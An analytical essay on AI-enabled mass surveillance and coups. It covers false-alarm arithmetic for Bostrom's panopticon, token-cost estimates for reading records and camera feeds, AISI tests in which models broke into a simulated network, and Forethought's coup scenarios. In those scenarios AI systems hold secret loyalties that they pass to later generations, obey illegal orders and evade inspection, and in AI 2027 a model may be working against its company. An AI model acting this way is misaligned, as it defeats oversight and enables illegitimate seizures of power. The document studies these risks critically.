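Bostrom also argues that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. That may be true, but only if governments use the tags against ordinary crime. The vulnerable-world hypothesis supports a much narrower power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. A system used only to detect weapons of mass destruction would save nothing on burglary, and extending it to burglary would raise more alarms and give officials many more reasons to examine people's lives.

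### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom gives no error rates for the software or the officers, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 8.2 billion people wear tags and that one in a million of them, or 8,200 people, is plotting mass destruction. Suppose also that the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 person-days, so that it flags each innocent wearer about once in 27 years. To achieve that rate while judging each wearer once a minute, it could make only one such mistake in about 14 million judgements.

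Even software this good would raise 820,000 false alarms a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each could handle 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the stations would need about 17,000 officers on duty each day. If the software instead raised one false alarm per 100 person-days, it would flag each innocent person three or four times a year. It would raise 82 million false alarms a day, and the stations would need 1.7 million officers on duty.

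The world could afford to staff the stations. The higher figure is one officer for every 4,800 people, whereas the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180. Software would do the routine watching, for which the Stasi could never hire enough people. If each officer worked 230 shifts a year, the stations would employ about 2.7 million officers. At $20,000 a year each, their wages would add a little under $7 to the annual cost per wearer.

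Officers would struggle because real alarms would be so rare. If each plotter set off one alarm a year, there would be about 22 real alarms a day among the 820,000 false ones, or one in roughly 36,500. An officer would meet a real plotter about once every three years. At the higher rate of false alarms, it would be once every 330 years, so almost every officer would retire without meeting one. Officers would still have to recognise a plotter when the alarm came, after dealing with thousands of people who had innocent explanations. If they wrongly cleared one plotter in a hundred, 82 would get through even if the software had flagged every plotter.

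Making the software more sensitive would catch more plotters but also raise more false alarms about innocent people. Officers would then have less time for each alarm unless the stations hired more officers.

If the whole system, including its officers, stopped 99.9 percent of a single group of 8,200 plotters, about eight would still succeed, and new plotters would keep appearing for as long as the technology existed. Civilization could probably survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom and van der Merwe accept this, writing that for a sufficiently destructive and easy technology even one person's escape would be "completely unacceptable".

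Engineers would find it hard to know in advance whether the system would catch 99.9 percent of plots, because there are so few real ones to test it on. To be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than one in a thousand, they would need it to catch about 3,000 staged plots in a row. For the one-in-76,000 miss rate needed for a civilization-ending pathogen, it would have to catch nearly 230,000 in a row. Actors playing terrorists may also behave differently from terrorists who have spent years studying the tags.

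Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In this example, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. Reaching even that ratio would take good detective work, because the raw alarms are wrong 36,500 times for every time they are right, so the officers' inquiries would have to improve the odds 365-fold.

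As a milder alternative to prison, Bostrom suggests making only listed "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If the list held the 8,200 plotters and a hundred innocent people for each, the lower error rate would produce about 80 false alarms a day, which two officers could handle. But people left off the list would not be watched. To stop 99.9 percent of plotters, the list could miss at most eight of them, and if it missed eight, the tags would have to catch every plotter on it. Governments would have to predict who will turn to mass murder before those people start preparing for it, which is probably harder than noticing the preparations.

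The tags might also increase the number of plotters, as Ćirković fears heavier policing in general could. Someone who is wrongly arrested, or repeatedly questioned by a voice from their necklace, could become aggrieved enough to start plotting.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused would spare people much of the daily intrusion. Bostrom concedes that it would also create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system built for limited use that a later ruler could switch to full repression. He explains the danger by quoting Julian Sanchez, then a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group.

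Sanchez was writing in June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. His colleague Roger Pilon and the law professor Richard Epstein had defended the programme, arguing among other things that its critics couldn't cite a single case of abuse. Sanchez disputed this, but he also thought it was the wrong test. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home, which the police could activate only with a warrant, and a police force that scrupulously obeyed the law for many years. The cameras would still be difficult to remove, and far too powerful if people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement ever gained control of them. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) praised the argument the day after his post.

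The legal writer Benjamin Wittes replied to Sanchez in *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (Cato Unbound, 2014). He agreed that the NSA's capabilities would be "the tools of a police state" in the wrong hands. But he trusted the laws and compliance systems that restrain the agency, much as he trusted the different rules and systems that restrain Washington's police.

The comparison with the police ignores how the size of the force, as well as the law, restrains them. Sanchez quotes the Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito, who observed that people had never expected the police to record a car's every movement for a long period, partly because the police "simply could not". Freedom tags would remove that practical limit and leave only the legal one, which a government can change. Wittes may well be right about the present agency under its present rules, but Sanchez worries about whoever runs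 it next.

Sanchez also cited evidence about how well oversight works now. The Justice Department's inspector general had found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain phone records. Agents disregarded the required procedures, made false statements to phone companies and to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance, and improperly acquired journalists' records. When the bureau discovered the problem internally after several years, superiors tried to cover it up, and the bureau repeatedly failed to report possible violations to the oversight board. Bostrom's design would presumably log everything an officer does automatically, which would make such concealment harder, though it would help less if the people concealing the misuse also ran the logs.

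### Structured transparency

Bostrom's main proposal for reducing the danger is "structured transparency". The information system would be designed to give decision-makers only the facts they legitimately need, and to run only with the permission of several independent parties. For example, an officer might learn that someone at a certain address was assembling a forbidden device without seeing any footage, and receive the person's name only after a court and an independent commission had both agreed. Cryptography can enforce such rules, for instance by splitting a digital key among seven institutions so that any five of them, but no fewer, can use it together.

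Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its job well and also resists being used for other purposes, though he says achieving one in practice is a separate question. His later essay with van der Merwe repeats the proposal but doesn't develop the design.

The number of alarms makes such a design much harder to run, because at 820,000 a day, nine or ten would arrive every second and no court could consider each one. The independent parties would have to approve general rules and let software apply them, so the protection would depend on who could change the rules. Yet the system would have to allow urgent changes, because a new method of attack might appear with only days of warning. A procedure that lets engineers add a new weapon overnight to what the software looks for could also let a government add the meetings of a banned party. Requiring more institutions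 to approve each change would slow down both this abuse and the response to a real attack.

Splitting a key also works only while the institutions holding the parts stay independent. A ruler who can replace the judges and commissioners doesn't need to break the encryption. Foreign key-holders would be harder to replace, but few governments would let foreigners block police access to the data. A ruler could also bypass the keys by ordering new software for the tags everyone already wears.

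In an endnote, Bostrom lists other ways a well-meant project could go wrong. People might subvert it while building it, or its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use. Even if it worked as intended, it might inspire other surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards. Better cryptography can't solve that last problem, because once one country had developed cheap, reliable tags, dictators could use them too.

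### Would building early prevent something worse?

Bostrom's claim that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one can hold even if the safeguards are imperfect. Let *p* be the chance that a crisis would otherwise lead to a rushed system, *c* the chance that a rushed system would end in totalitarianism, and *e* the chance that the early system would. If the early system fully replaces the rushed one, building it lowers the risk of totalitarianism only when *e* is less than *p* × *c*. If *c* is 50 percent and *p* is 80 percent, *e* must be below 40 percent. If *p* is only 10 percent, *e* must be below 5 percent. The argument is therefore strong only for people who already expect such a crisis.

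The early system also might not replace the rushed one. A frightened government would already have working tags and cameras when the pressure to drop the safeguards was greatest, and *e* has to include the chance that it would drop them.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, offers some evidence for both sides. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write it, said that Congress had intended to give the intelligence agencies targeted information for specific investigations. Officials later relied on the act to collect phone records in bulk, arguing that all the records were "relevant" because some would matter to a future investigation. This supports Bostrom's fear of powers created in a hurry. But the officials got around the limit by reinterpreting it, and they could do the same to limits written carefully in calmer times.

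Bostrom's last reply is that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against Type-1 threats. Whether it is depends on how much protection the High-tech Panopticon would provide. On the illustrative figures, it could save civilization from weapons that each destroy one city, but probably not from a pathogen that needs to be released only once. The system is least likely to work against the pathogen, which is the threat for which Bostrom's argument for watching everyone is strongest.

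## AI that reads everything: the claim and the cost estimates

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon depends on software that can interpret billions of feeds, which was still hypothetical when he wrote about it in 2019. Since 2023, several writers have argued that such software exists or soon will, and that it can also analyze the records that governments and companies already hold.

### Surveillance, spying and the shortage of readers

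Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy bugs the target's home and reports what they said. Phones and payment cards have automated surveillance, so companies and governments now do it in bulk. Spying still required human listeners, because even governments that could get into people's phones with spyware from firms such as NSO Group needed staff to sort through the conversations.

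Schneier, a security technologist, expects AI to end this shortage of listeners. A language model can reduce an hour's meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. It could also answer questions that no detective could. For instance, it could map a secret organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing everyone those people pass the instructions on to. Because computers save the data, investigators can also search old conversations between people whom nobody suspected at the time. Schneier accepts that the tools make mistakes, but says that human listeners do too, and that software, unlike a person, can be copied a million times.

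Schneier's distinction differs slightly from Zoe Hitzig's because he counts knowing what people said as spying, whereas she defines spying as inferring what they intend. The difference matters because software can get someone's words right and still misinterpret what they meant.

*Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) describes how AI is changing video surveillance. Older software could detect only the things it had been trained to recognise, and engineers needed huge numbers of pictures of each. Newer vision language models combine image recognition with general knowledge learned from text. Such a model might recognise a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Operators can also type requests in ordinary language. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives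 the example of a user who asks for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood.

Bank records show how much unread material may already exist. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Patrick McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, says that the network receives about 4 million of these reports a year and that nobody reads 99.99 percent of them. By his account, the federal government could manage only about 100 complex prosecutions a year when the system began around 1980. He thinks people tolerated the database partly because the government would use those prosecutions against drug traffickers and terrorists.

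AI can now read the reports at trivial cost. AI companies charge by the token, the unit in which their models process text and images. If each report runs to 2,000 tokens, a year's reports would come to 8 billion tokens, and a model could read them all for $800 at $0.10 per million tokens. Even at a hundred times that price, the total would be $80,000, or roughly one investigator's salary. The claim that AI removes the limit on reading is therefore largely correct for written records that a government already holds. The government would still need people to investigate whatever the model flagged.

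### Amodei's scenario

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei considered what a government could do with "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this might be only one or two years away, but cautioned that he did not mean anything in the essay to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

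AI surveillance is one of four tools that he fears an autocrat would use, alongside autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic planning. In his scenario, the AI can break into any computer and read all electronic communications. It also listens to in-person conversations, if the government can build or take over enough recording devices. It then produces a complete list of people who disagree with the government on any issue, including people who have never said so. The AI detects disloyalty forming across billions of conversations, and the government crushes it before it grows.

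Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public, such as on a street corner, without violating the Constitution. AI could then use the recordings to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

The steps make very different demands on technology.

| Step | What it assumes | Whether it needs powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into any computer | The government's AI beats every defender's and can stay inside unnoticed | Yes |
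| Read all communications | The government can copy the data out and pay to process it | No, once it has the data |
| Record conversations in person | Microphones are within earshot of everyone, and software can tell who is speaking | Probably not |
| List everyone who disagrees | People's words and habits reveal opinions they hide | Unclear |
| Crush disloyalty early | Somebody acts on the list, and acts in time | No, but it needs police or machines that can replace them |

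A government can skip the first step if it already has the messages or can order a telephone company to hand them over. It needs to break in to reach foreign networks, encrypted phones and privately owned cameras.

### Can AI break into any computer?

The most relevant test comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. It took five months to design, build and secure.

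Each model started on a networked computer without a login and had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the fictional company's research division. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

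But no person or AI system responded when the models broke into Zero Energy's network, although it ran automatic protection software. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists this among several limits of the test. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's defences. The network was small and used no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual for a company today.

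Defenders can make a large difference only if they respond to intrusions, and a state that wanted to read everything would encounter some that do and some that don't. In tests that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in August 2026, its staff broke into two organisations. A water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts (Starks 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*).

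Models also still fail against many real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones, the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories. So by late 2026 AI could break into many computers, and the number was rising fast, but it couldn't break into every computer its operator might choose.

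Cost is unlikely to stop a large state, since breaking into ten million networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 billion. Remaining unnoticed is a harder problem. The Zero Energy test ended once the model had the password, but surveillance requires access that lasts for months or years. Every intrusion could expose the flaw it used, which the software's maker can then fix for all its customers. Makers can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

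Amodei anticipates this reply. He accepts in a footnote that attack and defence in computing may be fairly balanced, but argues that this won't help if one country's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. The first step therefore depends on a large lead in AI as well as skill at hacking. A government spying on its own people might need a smaller lead, since he assumes that ordinary citizens would have no powerful AI, although they would still rely on phones and software from companies that had it.

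### Would the list of dissenters be any good?

Recording what people say would cost much more than reading it. If each of about 340 million Americans speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 20,000 tokens, a model could read transcripts of everything they said for about $250 million a year, or 73 cents a person, at $0.10 per million tokens. Making the transcripts would cost extra, but probably not much. McKenzie mentions a journalist who had every episode of Hillary Clinton's podcast transcribed for less than a dollar. The government would mainly lack microphones near every conversation and a reliable way to tell who was speaking. Schneier points out that voice assistants already listen all the time, although their makers weren't saving the conversations when he wrote.

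Models are already fairly good at detecting what people say indirectly. In the conversation with McKenzie, the journalist Garrison Lovely recalls that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, searched the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron and found employees discussing fraud through an analogy with the Cookie Monster. Human lawyers had found the same example, probably much more slowly. Lovely thinks a government could already ask a model who might be conspiring against it and get a ranked list of suspects.

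Amodei's list would also include people who never explicitly disagree in anything they say or do. Software might infer their views from their friends, purchases and habits. Yank-Jacobs cites a working paper in which economists used AI to guess the personalities of almost 100,000 business graduates from photographs of their faces. Making such guesses is easy, but a government would struggle to check them. It can compare a model's guesses with the views of people who speak openly, but those people may differ from the ones who keep quiet. If people know that software is listening, more of them will keep quiet, and the government will have worse evidence for checking the guesses.

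If 20 percent of the 340 million disagreed with the government on some issue and the software judged each person correctly 90 percent of the time, it would correctly list 61 million people, wrongly list 27 million and miss 7 million. A government could find this very useful as a rough map of discontent. But it couldn't arrest 88 million people, so it would have to pick out those likely to organise others. Such people would be rare, so this system would have the same problem with false alarms as Bostrom's. An autocrat may care less than Bostrom's officers about questioning innocent people, but would still have a limited number of police.

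Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI could break into every computer and make sense of all the world's information, surveillance should be well down the list of worries, because such an AI could do so much more. He expects that whoever had the most capital and the most such AI systems working for them would have the advantage in general. He also puts the chance of the powerful AI Amodei describes arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent.

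This is a strong objection to treating the whole scenario as a problem of surveillance. A government with millions of obedient geniuses would have many routes to power, and reading people's mail might be a minor one. But the objection doesn't apply to the middle of the scenario, because the models of 2026 can read messages a government already has without being geniuses. Amodei's essay is more convincing about listening to conversations on American street corners than about breaking into every computer in the world, because listening requires only microphones, cheap models and a government willing to use them.

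### Patel's estimate for every camera in America

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of this kind of reading in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. He assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras, that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds, and that each frame takes 1,000 tokens. He uses a price of $0.10 per million tokens, which he says buys a "pretty good" open-source model.

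One frame every ten seconds comes to 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 per camera. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which is about $93 per resident, compared with the $140 Bostrom assumed for his entire system. Patel rounds the total to $30 billion.

The imaginary city with 10,000 cameras needed 30,000 people to watch its screens. At these prices, it would pay $3.2 million a year. Watching all of Patel's cameras would take 300 million people a day, most of the population, working eight-hour shifts.

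Patel's estimate falls between two rough ones based on prices that Stanley collected a year earlier. The technologist Simon Willison calculated that one of Google's Gemini models could analyse his 68,000 photographs for $1.68, or about a quarter of Patel's price per frame. At that rate, Patel's total would fall to $7.8 billion. Stanley also found that streaming video to such a model seemed to cost about 10 cents an hour. Patel's sparse frames cost 3.6 cents an hour, so continuous video would raise his total to about $88 billion.

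He gives no source for the 100 million cameras. That would be one camera for every 3.4 residents, so most presumably belong to shops, offices and households. The cost is proportional to the number of cameras, but the frame rate and the price could change the total far more.

| Frame rate | $0.01 per million tokens | $0.10 per million tokens | $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | $0.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $53 billion |
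| One every ten seconds | $3.2 billion | $31.5 billion | $315 billion |
| One a second | $31.5 billion | $315 billion | $3.2 trillion |

The right frame rate depends on what the government wants to know. One frame every ten seconds would show who sat in a café or joined a demonstration. But somebody walking briskly covers about 14 metres in that time, so a camera in a doorway might miss them. One frame every ten seconds would also often miss a punch or a package changing hands, so it would be a poor way to look for the preparations that Bostrom wants to detect.

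Simple software could cut much of the cost by discarding frames in which nothing has moved. Stanley says that most commercial surveillance cameras already have some form of video analysis built in. If nine frames in ten showed no movement, Patel's estimate would fall to about $3.2 billion, or the government could look at the remaining frames ten times as often for the original price.

### How fast the price will fall

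Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year, so he puts the cost at $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He writes that by 2030, understanding everything that happens in the country might cost the government less than remodelling the White House. At his rate, the cost in 2030 would be only about $3 million. If he means a remodelling that costs a few hundred million dollars, the cost would fall to that level by 2028. Starting from the $30 billion that his rate implies for 2026, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year would be enough to reach $300 million by 2030.

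The tenfold figure is a common rule of thumb. The investment firm a16z used it in 2024, after finding that the price of matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had dropped from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching various levels of performance on six tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Patel's rate is near the slow end of Epoch AI's range. But the data stop in early 2025, and Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

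Epoch AI's tests cover exam questions, mathematics, programming and conversation, but not how well a model interprets a camera feed. Much of the fall in price also came from small, cheap models becoming able to do what only large ones could do before. The cheapest model in Epoch AI's data cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024, and the good open-source models in Patel's estimate cost $0.10 in March 2026. Over that period, buyers at the bottom of the market seem to have got better models for about the same price. Patel's total would fall to $300 million only if the price reached $0.001 per million tokens, a hundredth of what he assumed.

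Other measurements give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.10 years. Prices for the most advanced models showed no steady fall, largely because models that reason at length before answering cost far more.

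The table applies four of these rates to Patel's $31.5 billion.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Du, cheapest class of model | $8.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 3.2-fold | *The Price of Progress*, slower mathematics test | $3.0 billion | $290 million |
| 10-fold | Patel | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 40-fold | Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on science questions | $20 million | $12,000 |

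The last figure is not credible, since $12,000 would hardly pay for the electricity. Prices can fall very quickly while small models catch up with large ones, but the computation still costs money.

Prices from late 2026 don't settle which rate is right. eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, a reading list for company founders, gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September. That price is for cached input (text the model has already processed), so it wouldn't apply to camera frames, which are always new. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal price for cached input. If OpenAI offers the same discount, new input costs about $1 per million tokens, and running Patel's cameras on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $315 billion a year.

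According to the same list, Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026 for cheap, fast work, costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier. That fourfold fall is closer to the second row of the table than to Patel's rate. Both models are probably better than the job requires. A government that wanted only simple notes on each frame could keep using an open model from early 2026, and would benefit whenever that model became cheaper to run.

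Patel concludes that if the leading AI companies refuse to help with mass surveillance, the government only has to wait a year or so for an open-source model that can take notes on a camera feed. In hacking tests, at least, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed.

### What the estimate leaves out

Patel counts only what the model reads. The model would also have to write notes on what it sees, and AI companies usually charge more for writing than for reading. If it wrote 50 tokens about each frame at $0.40 per million, the notes would add about $6.3 billion a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of notes would cost about $15 million a year, while storing the pictures, at 100 kilobytes each, would cost about $7.6 billion. A government could avoid most of the storage cost by deleting the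 pictures, but it would then have no way to check the notes.

Sending the pictures to a data centre would need about 80 kilobits a second from each camera, far less than a video call uses. But many cameras record only to a device on site, and somebody would have to connect them. The government would first need access to the cameras, which it could get by asking or paying the owners, passing a law or breaking in. Amodei's hacking AI would solve the access problem, but Patel's estimate doesn't include such an AI. The cameras also wouldn't show "every single nook and cranny", as Patel puts it, because most rooms in most homes have no camera.

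To turn notes on separate frames into a record of a person, software also has to recognise that the woman outside the bank is the one who boarded a bus across town an hour later. If each resident passed 20 cameras a day and the software identified them correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it would still put 6.8 million sightings a day in the wrong person's file, or about one for each resident every 50 days. A single error could wrongly place someone at the scene of a crime or at a banned meeting.

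Stanley also cites researchers who found that most vision language models struggle to count or to judge the relative positions of objects, and sometimes describe things that aren't there. The trade publication IPVM tested one security company's product and got some results that were "incredibly impressive" and others that were "incredibly bad". Both findings date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models are better, but even a tiny error rate would cause trouble at this scale. One false alarm per million frames would mean 864,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to check, 18,000 officers would have to be on duty every day, not counting those sent to make arrests.

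A government can avoid most of these false alarms by starting with a specific person. McKenzie's example is Bob, who has annoyed somebody in power. Officials can tell a model to read every bank report, podcast transcript and camera note that mentions Bob and find something to use against him, without needing software that can pick him out of 340 million people. When McKenzie asked a model for every controversial thing he had ever said in public, it found an interview he had given to a student newspaper in 2003 and since forgotten.

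## AI-enabled coups and the part surveillance plays in them

A government that has used AI to find its opponents still needs people to arrest them. Police officers, soldiers and clerks can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, so rulers have always needed enough of them to cooperate. In April 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

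### Why rulers have needed other people

One of their examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy each refused and resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they turned his dismissal into a national scandal. Obedient software running the Justice Department would have carried out the order without any resignations.

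A coup needs many people to cooperate. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation deters coups because an officer who might join a winning coup won't join one he expects to fail. A commander with an army of obedient robots wouldn't have to persuade anyone to take part.

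Davidson and colleagues' argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that if such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies in 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

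### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors. One is "singular loyalty", which means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. In one example, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots later sometimes obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal. This could happen without anyone planning a coup when the army buys the robots, because leaders like obedient staff and engineers would find it hard to specify what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

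An AI system could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In April 2025 it would have been very difficult to build one unnoticed, because many engineers worked on each major model. Once AI does the engineering, a chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. An army might inspect its robots thoroughly and find nothing, because the software that designed them was already compromised.

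Inspectors would be more likely to find a hidden objective in a model if they could see how it was trained. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for such an objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. But a company with a large technical lead might be the only one able to inspect its own systems properly.

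The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading projects, or a government could merge projects for security. Within a project, AI could replace the researchers who now have access, leaving only executives or senior officials with it. They could use the AI to plan how to seize power, hack military systems or design weapons, while everyone else had much weaker tools.

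The report combines all three factors in a story about Dr Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government puts all leading AI development into one project and gives him very broad authority over it. After the project builds an AI that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the project's human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it.

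No outside organisation can detect the change, because the project is far ahead of everybody else. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to step up a confrontation with another country, Reeves sends combat robots to encircle the White House. The generals can't override them, and he declares himself head of state.

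Reeves never spies on anyone. He has replaced his researchers, so he doesn't have to look for whistleblowers among them, and the generals can't stop him even after they learn what he is doing.

A head of state could also stage a coup with military robots that openly obey them, or someone could stage one by hacking an army's robots. An executive could use automated factories to build a private force before the government noticed. None of these routes requires control of the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

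Surveillance matters more when a leader takes power gradually from inside the political system. In the report's story of an "executive coup", a head of state gains exclusive use of a huge AI workforce, and his party wins landslide elections. He uses the AI to watch the population, bring selective court cases against opponents and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. The attack gives him an excuse to claim emergency powers, and eventually he dissolves the legislature.

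### What surveillance does at each stage

Davidson and colleagues say little about surveillance. They write that loyal AI in government could make surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents easier. They also point out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders do so. The table separates what they state from what a reader might infer.

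| Stage | Possible use of surveillance | Whether the report states it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coup | Finding opponents to prosecute or discredit | Yes |
| Before the coup | Finding whistleblowers in an AI company or the army | No. AI replaces the people who might have spoken out |
| During the seizure | Seeing who is organising resistance and cutting them off | No. The plotters hack military channels to make the coup look already won |
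| Afterwards | Finding the organisers of strikes, protests and sabotage | Only by implication. AI replaces strikers, and in one story drones patrol the capital and crush opposition |

Surveillance could plausibly help plotters carry out a coup. A plotter who could read officers' messages would know which units were likely to resist, and could send each of them a different false report. But in most AI-enabled coup scenarios, the plotters succeed by making people unnecessary or misleading them, so they have less need for surveillance.

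### A few thousand people or everyone

Coup plotters don't need total surveillance, at least until they have seized power, because they can focus on the people best placed to stop them. In the United States, those people include 535 members of Congress, nine Supreme Court justices, 50 governors and several hundred generals and admirals. Adding senior civil servants, important journalists and the engineers at the leading AI companies might bring the total to 5,000.

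Watching 5,000 people around the clock would take about 21,000 staff on forty-hour weeks, less than a quarter of the Stasi's workforce in 1988. So a large secret police force could have done this long before AI. But 21,000 people would know about the operation, and any of them could expose it. With AI, perhaps a few dozen people would have to know. At the token price used earlier for reading everything Americans say, a model could read a year of conversations by all 5,000 people for less than $4,000, though planting the microphones would cost much more.

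A short list also makes false alarms manageable. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 would organise resistance and that software judges each person correctly 90 percent of the time. It would find 90 of the organisers and wrongly flag 490 other people. A small team could investigate all 580, whereas the same error rate applied to the whole country produced a list of 88 million. The software would still miss ten organisers, who might be enough to defeat a coup if they were determined and in the right positions.

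After the seizure, the new rulers would have to worry about far more people. How many they needed to watch would depend on how much work AI had taken over. If human engineers still ran the power stations, a strike could shut down the capital, so the rulers would need to know who was planning one. A strike by engineers would have little effect if robots ran them instead. A dictator would therefore benefit most from watching the whole population while the economy was only partly automated.

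A fully automated regime would still have some reason to watch people, because a few individuals could attack the ruler or sabotage a data centre. Davidson and colleagues think a coup's leaders could stay in power indefinitely, using AI to preserve their goals. They base this on loyal AI replacing human supporters, including the leaders' closest allies, and do not claim that the regime would have to monitor everybody.

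### Monitoring in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a similar struggle over control of AI in a story with dated events and two endings. The order of events shows who watches whom, even if the dates turn out to be wrong. In January 2027, about 200 employees of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and 50 government officials have official access to the full capabilities of its newest model. Chinese spies also know about the model.

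In May 2027 OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. In August the White House has the company's employees wiretapped, which catches the last Chinese spy. In October a whistleblower still leaks a memo to the *New York Times* warning that the latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company.

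Even in a story with very capable AI, close monitoring of one company's staff fails to stop a leak. The story is fiction and can't show how well wiretaps work, but the outcome is plausible because a whistleblower may need to contact a journalist only once, whereas a spy has to report to a handler repeatedly.

After the leak, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In both endings it votes 6–4.

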